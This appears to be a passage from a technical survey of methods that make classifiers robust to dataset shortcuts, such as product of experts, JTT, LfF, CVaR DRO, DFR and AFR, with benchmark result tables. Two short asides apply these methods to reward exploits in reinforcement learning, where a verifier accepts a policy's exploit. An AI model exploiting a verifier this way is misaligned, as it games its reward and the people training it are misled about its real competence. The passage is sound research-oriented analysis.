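The table gives accuracy for the first two and F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, for the third. The main model for HANS was BERT, trained on MultiNLI.

| Method | VQA-CP | HANS | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.2 | 62.4 | 42.5 |
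| Reweighting | 40.1 | 69.2 | 41.6 |
| Product of experts | 39.9 | 67.9 | 47.2 |
| Learned-mixin | 48.7 | 64.0 | 42.3 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 52.1 | 66.2 | 51.8 |

No method was best on all three datasets. Reweighting did best on HANS with BERT, but its results varied a lot between runs. Learned-mixin +H had the highest scores on the other two. Those scores are optimistic because the researchers had no validation data with a similar shift and chose the strength of the method's penalty on the test sets. The strengths they chose ranged from 0.005 to 2.0 across all their experiments. The penalty matters most on SQuAD, where adding it raised the average g from 0.13 to 5.16. Without it, the method did no better there than ordinary training.

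The bias-only model for SQuAD was also designed using knowledge of the test. The researchers left pronouns and numbers out of its word matching because the distracting sentences never share them with the question. When they included them, the score for learned-mixin +H fell from 51.8 to 48.3.

Learned-mixin without the penalty still gained 9.5 points on VQA-CP, but a method can score well on that benchmark whether or not the model uses the image. The benchmark's designers made common training answers rare in the test set and rare ones common, so a method can gain points just by avoiding common training answers. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), which lists learned-mixin among the affected methods, reports that guessing at random from the inverted training frequencies beat the best published methods on some types of question.

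Debiasing usually lowers scores on ordinary data. On the standard SQuAD test, F1 fell from 80.6 to 78.6 with the product of experts and to 75.9 with learned-mixin +H. On MultiNLI, the drops with BERT were about a point or less. Clark and colleagues suggest that scores fall partly because the main model learns little from examples that the bias-only model already gets right, which reduces the effective amount of training data.

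Protection against one shortcut doesn't necessarily extend to others. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, built separate bias-only models for word overlap, for the second sentence alone and for sentence length. A product of experts with the word-overlap model raised accuracy on HANS from 63.8% to 71.0%, but lowered it from 73.9% to 70.1% on a test of misleading surface patterns in the second sentence. Multiplying all three bias-only models into the prediction gave 61.5% on HANS, below the 63.8% without debiasing. Training three models with reweighting, one for each shortcut, and combining their predictions worked better, with 72.5% on HANS and no loss on the other test. However, this requires running three models, and ensembles often improve accuracy even without debiasing.

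A good bias-only model shows that a feature predicts the label, but the main model may not be using that feature. *UNMASK* (2026) reports eight features of film reviews that predicted sentiment but had no causal effect on the model's output when the researchers intervened on them. Debiasing against these features left accuracy on other review and tweet datasets mostly unchanged or lower. One method, which erases the features from the model's internal representation, also cut accuracy on the original reviews from 92.1% to 72.2%. The experiment used one architecture and one random seed.

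### A recent test on sentence pairs

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, applied a bias-only model to SNLI, a dataset similar to MultiNLI. The bias-only model saw only the second sentence of each pair. With debiasing instead of ordinary training, the main model's agreement with the bias-only model's predictions fell from 49.85% to 45.0%, and its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%.

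The method is a form of reweighting, despite the title. It divides each example's loss by the bias-only model's confidence raised to the power 1.5, and does not combine the two models' predictions. Confidence means the highest probability the bias-only model gives to any class. If it gives 0.8 to the correct class on one example and 0.8 to a wrong class on another, both examples get the same weight. The methods of Clark and colleagues would emphasize the second example, because it is an exception to the shortcut.

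The drop in agreement is also hard to interpret. A model that was always right would agree with the bias-only model as often as the bias-only model was right. Mathew gives the bias-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. The 57.7% figure can't come from the same model and test set as the 45.0% agreement, because two models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must both be right, and so agree, on at least 46.8% of the examples. If 45.8% is correct, 45.0% is about the agreement one would expect from a model that was always right. The study has no result on HANS or a similar established test, so it provides little evidence of how the model would do where the shortcut fails.

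### Shortcuts that nobody has described

The methods so far require the practitioner to know what input to give the bias-only model, but Sanh and colleagues' method does not. They give a small model the whole input and rely on its limited capacity to make it learn mostly shortcuts. Their small model was a version of BERT with 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the main model. It reached 67% accuracy on MultiNLI, compared with 84% for the main model with ordinary training.

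The researchers looked at 1,000 training examples on which the small model was confidently wrong. It had predicted a contradiction for 46% of them, nearly all with a negation word in the second sentence. For another 51%, it had predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, and in most of those the two sentences shared many words. The small model had thus learned two shortcuts that other researchers had already identified by hand.

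Sanh and colleagues then trained the main model in a product of experts with the small one. The table splits HANS into pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| Main model, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| Main model, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
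| Main model, both losses | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

The product of experts gained 30 points on the exceptions and lost 17 on the other half, so accuracy on HANS as a whole rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. Clark and colleagues achieved about the same result with a bias-only model designed for word overlap. Adding the main model's ordinary loss at a weight of 0.3 (last row) recovers most of the lost accuracy but gives up about half the gain on the exceptions.

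In *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue that a small model trained on all classes at once is not biased enough. In their tests, models trained to separate one class from the rest relied more on shortcuts and less on the intended features. They therefore train one small "bias expert" for each class. They use a first small model to identify the easy examples, then train each expert with more weight on the easy examples of its own class and the hard examples of the others. The experts' outputs together form b in the usual product.

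This method reached 72.6% accuracy on HANS, compared with 67.9% for the approach of Sanh and colleagues with both losses. Training the experts without the extra weighting gave 70.0%, and keeping the weighting but not the separate classes gave 68.5%, so both changes helped. Jeon and colleagues also tested the method on a fact-checking test in which the claim alone doesn't reveal the answer, where accuracy rose from 63.1% with ordinary training to 68.1%. On PAWS, which asks whether two similarly worded questions mean the same thing, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 58.1%, but it fell from 91.0% to 86.8% on ordinary question pairs.

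### Enough exceptions to learn from

All these methods depend on training examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. To test what happens as such examples become rarer, Sanh and colleagues took 20,000 MultiNLI examples and added a token that indicated the correct class with a probability they could vary. They then tested on data where the token was random. Once the token was right at least 60% of the time, the product of experts was more accurate than ordinary training. As the probability approached 100%, its accuracy dropped as well, because the small model was wrong on almost none of the training examples.

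This limit matters for reward exploits. In RLVR the reward replaces the label, so an exception would be a rollout where the policy tries the exploit and the verifier rejects it. If the verifier accepts the exploit on every prompt, there are no exceptions, and a bias-only model of the exploit would make no errors for the policy to learn from.

Exceptions also become scarce when the bias-only model is too good. When Sanh and colleagues tried larger bias-only models, the main model at first did better on HANS. But with a bias-only model of 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on pairs where the shortcut is wrong, 3% on pairs where it is right and 28% on MultiNLI, which is below chance for three classes. A bias-only model of that size gets many examples right by using the features that the main model is supposed to learn. The main model then receives little gradient from those examples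 and much more from those the bias-only model gets wrong, so it answers against the shortcut even where the shortcut is correct. A practitioner who doesn't know the shortcut can control this only through the size or training of the bias-only model. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) found that results with the weak-learner method were particularly sensitive to model size and random seed.

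### What the main model still represents

A model that does better on HANS may have stopped representing word overlap internally, or it may still represent it but use it differently. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that receive only a model's internal representation of an example. Each probe had to predict whether the example contained the shortcut, for instance whether every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first.

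They measured how easily the probe could learn this by how far it compressed the answers. A compression of 1 means that it did no better than guessing, and higher values mean that the information is easier to extract. These are some of their results for models trained on MultiNLI, with accuracy on the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer:

| Model | Compression | HANS, shortcut wrong |
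|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 1.4 | Not tested |
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | Not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, small bias-only model | 3.6 | 63.5% |
| Product of experts, word-overlap model | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| Debiased focal loss, small bias-only model | 4.8 | 75.3% |

Debiased focal loss multiplies each example's loss by (1 − b)^γ, where b is the probability the bias-only model gives to the true label. At γ = 1 it is the reweighting method of Clark and colleagues. The shortcut was easier to extract from every debiased model in the table than from the ordinary model, and easiest from the model that did best on HANS. Raising γ also made the shortcut easier to extract.

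Robustness and extractability were positively correlated in six of the seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, with correlations ranging from 0.29 to 0.76. Each correlation was based on only six to eight models. Some individual models did not fit the pattern. On SNLI, two debiased models did better than the ordinary one on the HANS exceptions but had lower compression.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, repeated the probing on MultiNLI and got a similar result. A probe for word overlap was right 88.8% of the time on ordinary BERT, 90.4% after reweighting and 92.4% after training with a product of experts. They conclude that these methods change which label the model predicts when the shortcut is present, but do not remove the shortcut from the model's representation.

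This isn't necessarily a defect, since a model has to detect the word "not" to understand a sentence, and Mendelson and Belinkov note that easier access to such features may even help it generalize. But it means that doing well on a test like HANS is no evidence that the model has lost the information it would need to use the shortcut again.

Lyu and colleagues propose a method that changes the representation directly, pulling together examples that have the same label but differ in the shortcut, and pushing apart examples that have different labels but are similar in the shortcut. A bias-only model measures how similar the examples are in the shortcut. The method lowered the probe's accuracy to 85.4% for word overlap and from 85.4% to 80.3% for negation words, so most of the information about the shortcuts remained in the representation.

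Debiasing may also weaken when developers train a smaller model to imitate a debiased one, a common way to reduce running costs. Cheng and colleagues tried this with several methods, including products of experts with a second-sentence model and with a weak learner. The smaller models generally relied more on shortcuts than the models they imitated, and imitating a larger model didn't reliably help. The researchers suggest that the imitator can amplify any bias the original retains. Debiasing the smaller model directly gave about the same accuracy as imitation where the shortcut fails, so debiasing a large model first adds little robustness to the small one.

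## When the shortcut is unknown: training twice and upweighting the errors

Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, needs no description of the shortcut and no group labels in the training data. Like the weak-learner method of Sanh and colleagues, it relies on a limited model to find the shortcut, but it uses that model only once, to pick out examples. It has four steps:

1. Train a first model with ERM for T epochs.
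2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies, which form the error set.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
4. Train the final model on the new set with ERM, and discard the first model.

The first model has to be weak, because a network trained until it fits every example would have no errors to upweight. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) reports that when a shortcut is harmful, the loss on examples that follow it quickly drops to almost zero, while the loss on the exceptions rises before it falls. A model stopped after the first loss drops but before the second starts to fall has learned the shortcut but hasn't yet memorized the exceptions.

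Liu and colleagues stopped the first model after 60 epochs on Waterbirds, where full training ran for up to 300, and after one or two epochs on their other datasets. Stopping too early also hurts, because the first model's errors are then less informative. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and lower when it trained for fewer or more.

Suppose a training set has 950 examples that follow the shortcut and 50 that break it. The first model misclassifies 20 of the 950 and 40 of the 50, and λ is 20.

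| | Examples | In the error set | Copies in the second run | Share of the second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 950 | 20 | 20 × 20 + 930 = 1,330 | 62% |
| Minority | 50 | 40 | 40 × 20 + 10 = 810 | 38% |

The minority's share of the training weight rises from 5% to 38%, even though a third of the error set comes from the majority.

### Results on four benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tuned every method by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Each cell below gives worst-group test accuracy, then average test accuracy, in percent. CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure (LfF) are other methods that give more weight to examples with high losses.

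| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | LfF | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 / 97.3 | 75.9 / 96.0 | 78.0 / 91.2 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.2 / 95.6 | 64.4 / 82.5 | 77.2 / 85.1 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 / 82.4 | 68.0 / 82.0 | 70.2 / 80.8 | 72.6 / 78.6 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 / 92.6 | 60.5 / 92.5 | 58.8 / 92.5 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

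On average, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 16.2 points higher than ERM's, and its average accuracy was 4.2 points lower. JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, the only method in the table that uses group labels in training. The share ranged from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments.

JTT's gain over ERM depends on how well ERM is tuned. JTT's worst-group accuracy is higher than that of Idrissi and colleagues' better-tuned ERM by only 1.2 points on Waterbirds, 1.4 on CelebA, 5.0 on MultiNLI and 8.0 on CivilComments. This comparison isn't quite fair, because JTT might also have improved with a wider hyperparameter search, but much of the 16.2-point gain may come from an ERM baseline that could have been tuned better.

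JTT also helps less when the groups don't come from a single shortcut. In *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict star ratings from reviews. They treated each reviewer as a group and tested only on reviewers who weren't in the training data. JTT's worst-group accuracy was lower than ERM's on Amazon reviews (9.3% against 12.0%) and film reviews (10.0% against 15.0%), and about the same on Yelp (19.0% against 18.0%). These figures are noisy. Each Amazon reviewer in the test set had 75 reviews, so the difference on Amazon amounts to two reviews.

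### What the error sets contain

Liu and colleagues used the training group labels, which JTT never receives, to check which groups the first model's errors came from. The worst group here is the one on which ERM had the lowest accuracy.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of the training data | Worst group's share of the error set | Share of the worst group that is in the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
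| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

The error sets contain most of the worst group but also many other examples. On MultiNLI, where JTT closed the least of the gap, the worst group is only about twice as common in the error set as in the training data.

For Waterbirds, the researchers also report how much more common each group is in the error set than in the training data. Combining those ratios with the group sizes and the λ of 100 that they chose gives the approximate make-up of the second run:

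| Group | Training data | Error set | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 1% | 13% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 53% | 48% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 27% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 19% | 16% |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model gets these wrong because waterbirds of any kind are rare, at 23% of the training images. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every example in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%, so the mix of groups matters much more than the particular images.

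JTT thus works partly by balancing the classes. In another test, the researchers used the true group labels to upweight only the exceptions to the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT's on both. On CivilComments, membership in the error set depends almost entirely on class. Toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in it as in the training data, whichever identity they mention, while non-toxic ones are less than a tenth as common. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the labels alone does about as well as group DRO on that dataset.

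### Learning from Failure and CVaR DRO

Nam and colleagues developed LfF after finding that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the task. They colored handwritten digits so that color nearly always matched the digit. A network trained on these images to name the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on test images whose colors were unrelated to the digits, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on images with unrelated colors. The same correlation hardly affected a network trained to name the color, which reached 99.97% accuracy.

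LfF trains two networks side by side. The first learns the shortcut with a loss called generalized cross entropy:

(1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient is the usual one multiplied by p^q. At q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its usual influence, while one with p = 0.04 keeps 20%. Training therefore favors the examples the network already fits well, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut.

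The second network, which the developer keeps, weights each example by

loss of the first network / (loss of the first network + loss of the second network)

For an example that follows the shortcut, the losses might be 0.1 and 0.4, which gives a weight of 0.2. For an exception, they might be 3 and 1, which gives a weight of 0.75. When colors matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, LfF raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4% on test images whose colors were unrelated to the digit. Group DRO, which had the color labels, reached 59.7%.

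CVaR DRO, named after the conditional value at risk, uses only one model. It minimizes the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest losses. No group that makes up at least α of the data can have a higher average loss than this, so keeping it low protects every such group without group labels. The drawback is that the method guards against high loss on every possible subset of that size, and most of these subsets have nothing to do with the shortcut.

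On Waterbirds, α = 0.2 worked best, so the method trains on the 960 or so images with the highest loss at any time, while the worst group has 56 images. Liu and colleagues tracked this high-loss set during training. The worst group's share of the set varied between 1% and 10%, and at times the set contained as few as 20% of the group's examples, whereas JTT's error set always contains the same 87.5% of them. On CelebA, the best α was the smallest group's share of the training data, and the high-loss set contained only 13% of that group.

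The researchers suspected that CVaR DRO does worse because it keeps recomputing which examples to upweight. To test this, they changed JTT so that, during the second run, it replaced the error set with the final model's current errors.

| Error set recomputed | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| Every 10 epochs | 77.1% |
| Every 20 epochs | 72.1% |
| Every 30 epochs | 86.8% |
| Every 50 epochs | 88.6% |
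| Never | 86.7% |

They conclude that keeping the set fixed appears to be critical, but their table shows only that frequent changes do a lot of harm. Changing the set every 50 epochs gave the best result of all. They offer a similar explanation for LfF, since training two networks together also keeps changing the weights, but they didn't test it separately.

LfF and CVaR DRO can still help when the training data contain no exceptions. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports results on a version of Waterbirds with a 100% correlation between bird and background. Worst-group accuracy was 46.4% for ERM, 58.0% for CVaR DRO and 61.5% for LfF. The latter two may have helped because some images fit the shortcut less clearly than others and so had higher losses. All three methods scored at least 15 points higher on the usual version, where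 5% of the training images are exceptions.

### Tuning still needs group labels

None of these methods uses group labels in training, but the results above depend on them for choosing settings. Liu and colleagues repeated the tuning with average validation accuracy as the criterion:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
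|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

JTT tuned without group labels did worse on both datasets than ERM tuned with them. Tuning for average accuracy tended to select weaker penalties and longer training, which let the network fit the training data. This dependence on group labels for tuning also makes it harder to choose between methods.

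The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, JTT reached 86.9% with 119 labeled validation images, a tenth of the original set, but only 76.0% with half that many. On CelebA, 993 images were enough. Labeling even these images requires knowing what the shortcut is, so JTT doesn't entirely solve the problem of an unknown shortcut.

### When the errors are in the labels

A model's prediction can also count as an error because the example's label is wrong. Suppose 50 of the 950 majority examples from earlier are mislabeled. The first model predicts their true class, so all 50 are added to the error set.

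| | Examples | In the error set | Copies in the second run | Share of the second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, correctly labeled | 900 | 20 | 1,280 | 41% |
| Majority, mislabeled | 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 32% |
| Minority | 50 | 40 | 810 | 26% |

The mislabeled examples now have more weight than the minority examples. They are also harmful, because the label "waterbird" on an image of a landbird on land matches neither the bird nor the background. Among the majority examples in the second run, wrong labels are almost as common as correct ones, and with λ = 30 they would be slightly more common.

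*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) measured the effect by flipping a share of the training labels at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, clean | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise | CelebA, clean | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
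| LfF | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

With 10% label noise, JTT was already worse than ERM on Waterbirds. With 20%, even its average accuracy was 13.5%, far below chance, so the final model had mostly learned to give the wrong answer. This is expected when λ is large. If a share p of the labels is wrong and all of those examples enter the error set, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones once λ exceeds (1 − p)/p. At 20% noise the threshold is 4, and Liu and colleagues used λ = 100 on this dataset.

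CVaR DRO has a similar weakness. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that distributionally robust optimization did relatively poorly and was very unstable on large real datasets, and traced this partly to outliers. CVaR puts all its weight on the examples with the highest losses, which are likely to include outliers (*Contextures*, 2025). DORO modifies the objective to stop the model from overfitting to suspected outliers.

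Making the first model robust to noise doesn't rescue JTT. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, point out that a robust model correctly disagrees with a wrong label, which is exactly what puts the example in the error set. (A first RL run meant to find exploits faces the opposite difficulty, since the verifier marks exploits as correct and they don't show up as errors.)

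END, Oh and colleagues' method, selects examples on which the first model is uncertain, whatever their labels. The model is confident about a landbird on land even if the image is mislabeled, but uncertain about a waterbird on land because the bird and background conflict. This works only if the model doesn't memorize wrong labels or become overconfident, so END uses a noise-resistant loss, a penalty on confident predictions and an average over several snapshots of the model. END lost at most 5 points at 30% label noise. On clean Waterbirds, it did slightly worse than JTT.

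Stromberg and colleagues first replace each example's label with the majority label among its nearest neighbors, comparing examples by the features that the network passes to its last layer. They then find the error set and retrain only the last layer. This can fail when the noise is concentrated in small groups, where the neighbors' labels may be wrong too. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped labels only in the two minority groups of Waterbirds. As the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, worst-group accuracy with neighbor correction fell from 88.1% to 7.5%.

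### Better guesses about the groups

Later methods try to identify the true groups more accurately than JTT's error set does. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) introduces Group Inference via data Comparison (GIC), which trains a classifier to predict the shortcut feature. GIC uses a second dataset, such as a validation set, in which the groups occur in different proportions. The classifier's output must predict the label well in the training data but relate to it differently in the second dataset. The background meets both conditions, while the intended feature meets only the first, because a bird that looks like a waterbird is labeled a waterbird in both datasets.

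Han and Zou tested how much GIC's better groups help by themselves by using them with the same upsampling as JTT. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 81.5% with ERM's errors to 87.2% with GIC's groups. On Waterbirds, it rose only from 83.8% to 84.1%. Combining GIC with a method that blends training images from different inferred groups gave better results on both datasets.

GIC needs group labels only to decide when to stop training. Other methods also train on the group labels in the validation set. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) uses them to train a network that predicts the group of every training example. CROIS, introduced in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022), doesn't infer groups. It trains a network with ERM, then uses half of the labeled validation set to retrain the last layer with group DRO and the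 other half to choose the best version. With only 5% of the validation labels, CROIS reached 87.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 76.0% for JTT.

POTER, the method of Jo and colleagues, builds a reference set from validation examples in the minority groups. It then computes how to rearrange the training data to match the reference with the least total change, measured by features from a pretrained network. Examples are compared only within the same class, and those that fit the reference get more weight. A landbird on land mislabeled as a waterbird doesn't look like the waterbirds in the reference, so it gets little weight. After this calculation, POTER needs only one ordinary training run. With 30% random label noise on Waterbirds, it reached 85.3%, compared with 68.9% for neighbor correction and 52.2% for group DRO.

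| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Tuning | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% | Jo and colleagues |
| GIC with blending | Tuning | 86.3% | 89.4% | 72.5% | Jo and colleagues |
| SSA | Predicting groups, tuning | 89.0% | 89.8% | 69.9% | Jo and colleagues |
| CROIS | Retraining the last layer, tuning | 90.9% | 88.5% | 70.3% | Nguyen and colleagues |
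| POTER | Building the reference set | 90.9% | 90.4% | 71.0% | Jo and colleagues |
| Group DRO | Every training example, tuning | 90.6% | 89.3% | 69.0% | Jo and colleagues |

The later methods come close to group DRO or slightly exceed it on these benchmarks. On Waterbirds, the three that learn from the validation labels do better than the two that use them only for tuning. POTER also needs those labels to be representative, and it is an open question how well it would do if the validation set were missing a group.

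Group labels can be wrong as well. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) found that methods that retrain the last layer with group labels do worse when the labels are noisy. On several datasets with 5% label noise, methods that relied on the labels did worse than a two-stage method that used a heavily regularized first model to find the minority examples.

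In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) proposes a way to detect exceptions to the shortcut without group labels or a stopping time. Kumar trains a network until it fits all the data, then applies a fixed perturbation to each training input and records whether the prediction changes. Predictions based on the shared shortcut rarely change, while those for memorized exceptions change far more often. Rebalancing the training data with the detected examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true group labels.

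## Choosing a method and checking that it worked

CROIS and several other recent methods retrain only the last layer of a network, which would achieve little if the network had learned only the shortcut during ordinary training. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks often learn the intended features too, but give the shortcut too much weight in the final prediction. If they are right, a practitioner can repair a trained network with a fairly small set of balanced examples.

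### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks with ERM on three versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on ordinary images and on images of the same birds against a plain gray background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images that follow the shortcut | Ordinary test images | Gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
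| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The third network had no exceptions to learn from, but it recognized birds on gray almost as well as the first. This may be partly due to pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The researchers therefore also trained small networks from scratch on stacked pictures, with an easy digit on top as the shortcut and a harder picture below as the task. When 95% or 99% of the images followed the shortcut, a new last layer could classify the lower picture almost as well as a network trained only on the lower pictures. At 100%, this failed when the lower picture was a photograph of a car or truck.

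Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Take a held-out set with group labels, and discard examples until every group is as small as the smallest.
3. Replace the network's last layer with a new one trained on the balanced set, and leave all other layers unchanged.

The third step is an ordinary logistic regression, with a penalty that lets it drop irrelevant features. The researchers repeat it on ten random balanced subsets and average the results. Only the strength of the penalty needs tuning, and training takes minutes. DFR's worst-group accuracy was slightly higher than group DRO's on Waterbirds (92.9% against 91.4%) and about the same on CelebA and CivilComments, but 3 points lower on MultiNLI.

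Kirichenko and colleagues found that DFR works considerably better when it retrains on held-out data than when it reuses training data. They also stress that discarding examples from the larger groups works better than sampling the small groups more often.

A retrained last layer can use only the features that earlier layers pass on. Image classifiers often rely more on texture than on shape. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on images without the original textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They trained the new classifier on features selected from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy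 on several benchmarks.

### Doing the same without group labels

DFR needs group labels for its balanced set. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replace the labels with the network's own errors. Their method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training data and retrains the last layer on the other 20%. Each held-out example gets a weight proportional to

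exp(−γp) / n

Here p is the probability the first network gave to the correct label, n is the number of held-out examples in that class, and γ controls how much a low p raises an example's weight. At γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.1 gets 42 times the weight of one from the same class with p = 0.95. On Waterbirds, this setting gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight.

Unlike JTT, AFR doesn't have to stop training its first model early. This model never trains on the held-out examples, so its errors on them remain visible even after it fits all its training data. AFR added an average of 6% to ERM's training time, while JTT added 205%.

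The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent. The task in the last row is to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two collections, and the shortcut is the collection an image comes from.

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | AFR | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 / 97.3 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 90.4 / 94.2 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA | 47.2 / 95.6 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 82.0 / 91.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
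| MultiNLI | 67.9 / 82.4 | 72.6 / 78.6 | 73.4 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 / 92.6 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 68.7 / 89.8 | 70.1 / 87.2 |
| Chest X-rays | 4.4 / 95.3 | 52.3 / 64.2 | 56.0 / 70.1 | 59.8 / 64.2 |

AFR still needs group labels for tuning, but very few. On Waterbirds, it achieved nearly its full gain with five labeled validation examples, while DFR overfitted to the same five and did worse than ERM. With more labels, DFR can outperform AFR, as it did on CelebA.

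CelebA also shows a limit of using errors as a substitute for groups. The second-worst group is 14 times as large as the worst, so it receives most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find better weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it couldn't balance the groups either. They conclude that JTT, like any other method that reweights examples using only this information, is unlikely to do as well as possible on CelebA.

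### Whether the benchmarks agree

Most of these comparisons rest on the same few datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods and found that the benchmarks often give conflicting results. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds but the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

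They propose that a valid benchmark should pass three tests:

- **ERM failure:** a model trained with ERM does much worse on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agrees less with dissimilar ones.

The third test needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train one model with ERM and another with group reweighting, then compare the probabilities the two models give to the correct labels in the worst group:

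K = log (probability under the reweighted model / probability under the ERM model)

K is high when the shortcut accounts for much of the task's difficulty. In the table, both spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. A higher value in the last column means agreement falls more steeply as the difference in K grows.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
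|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
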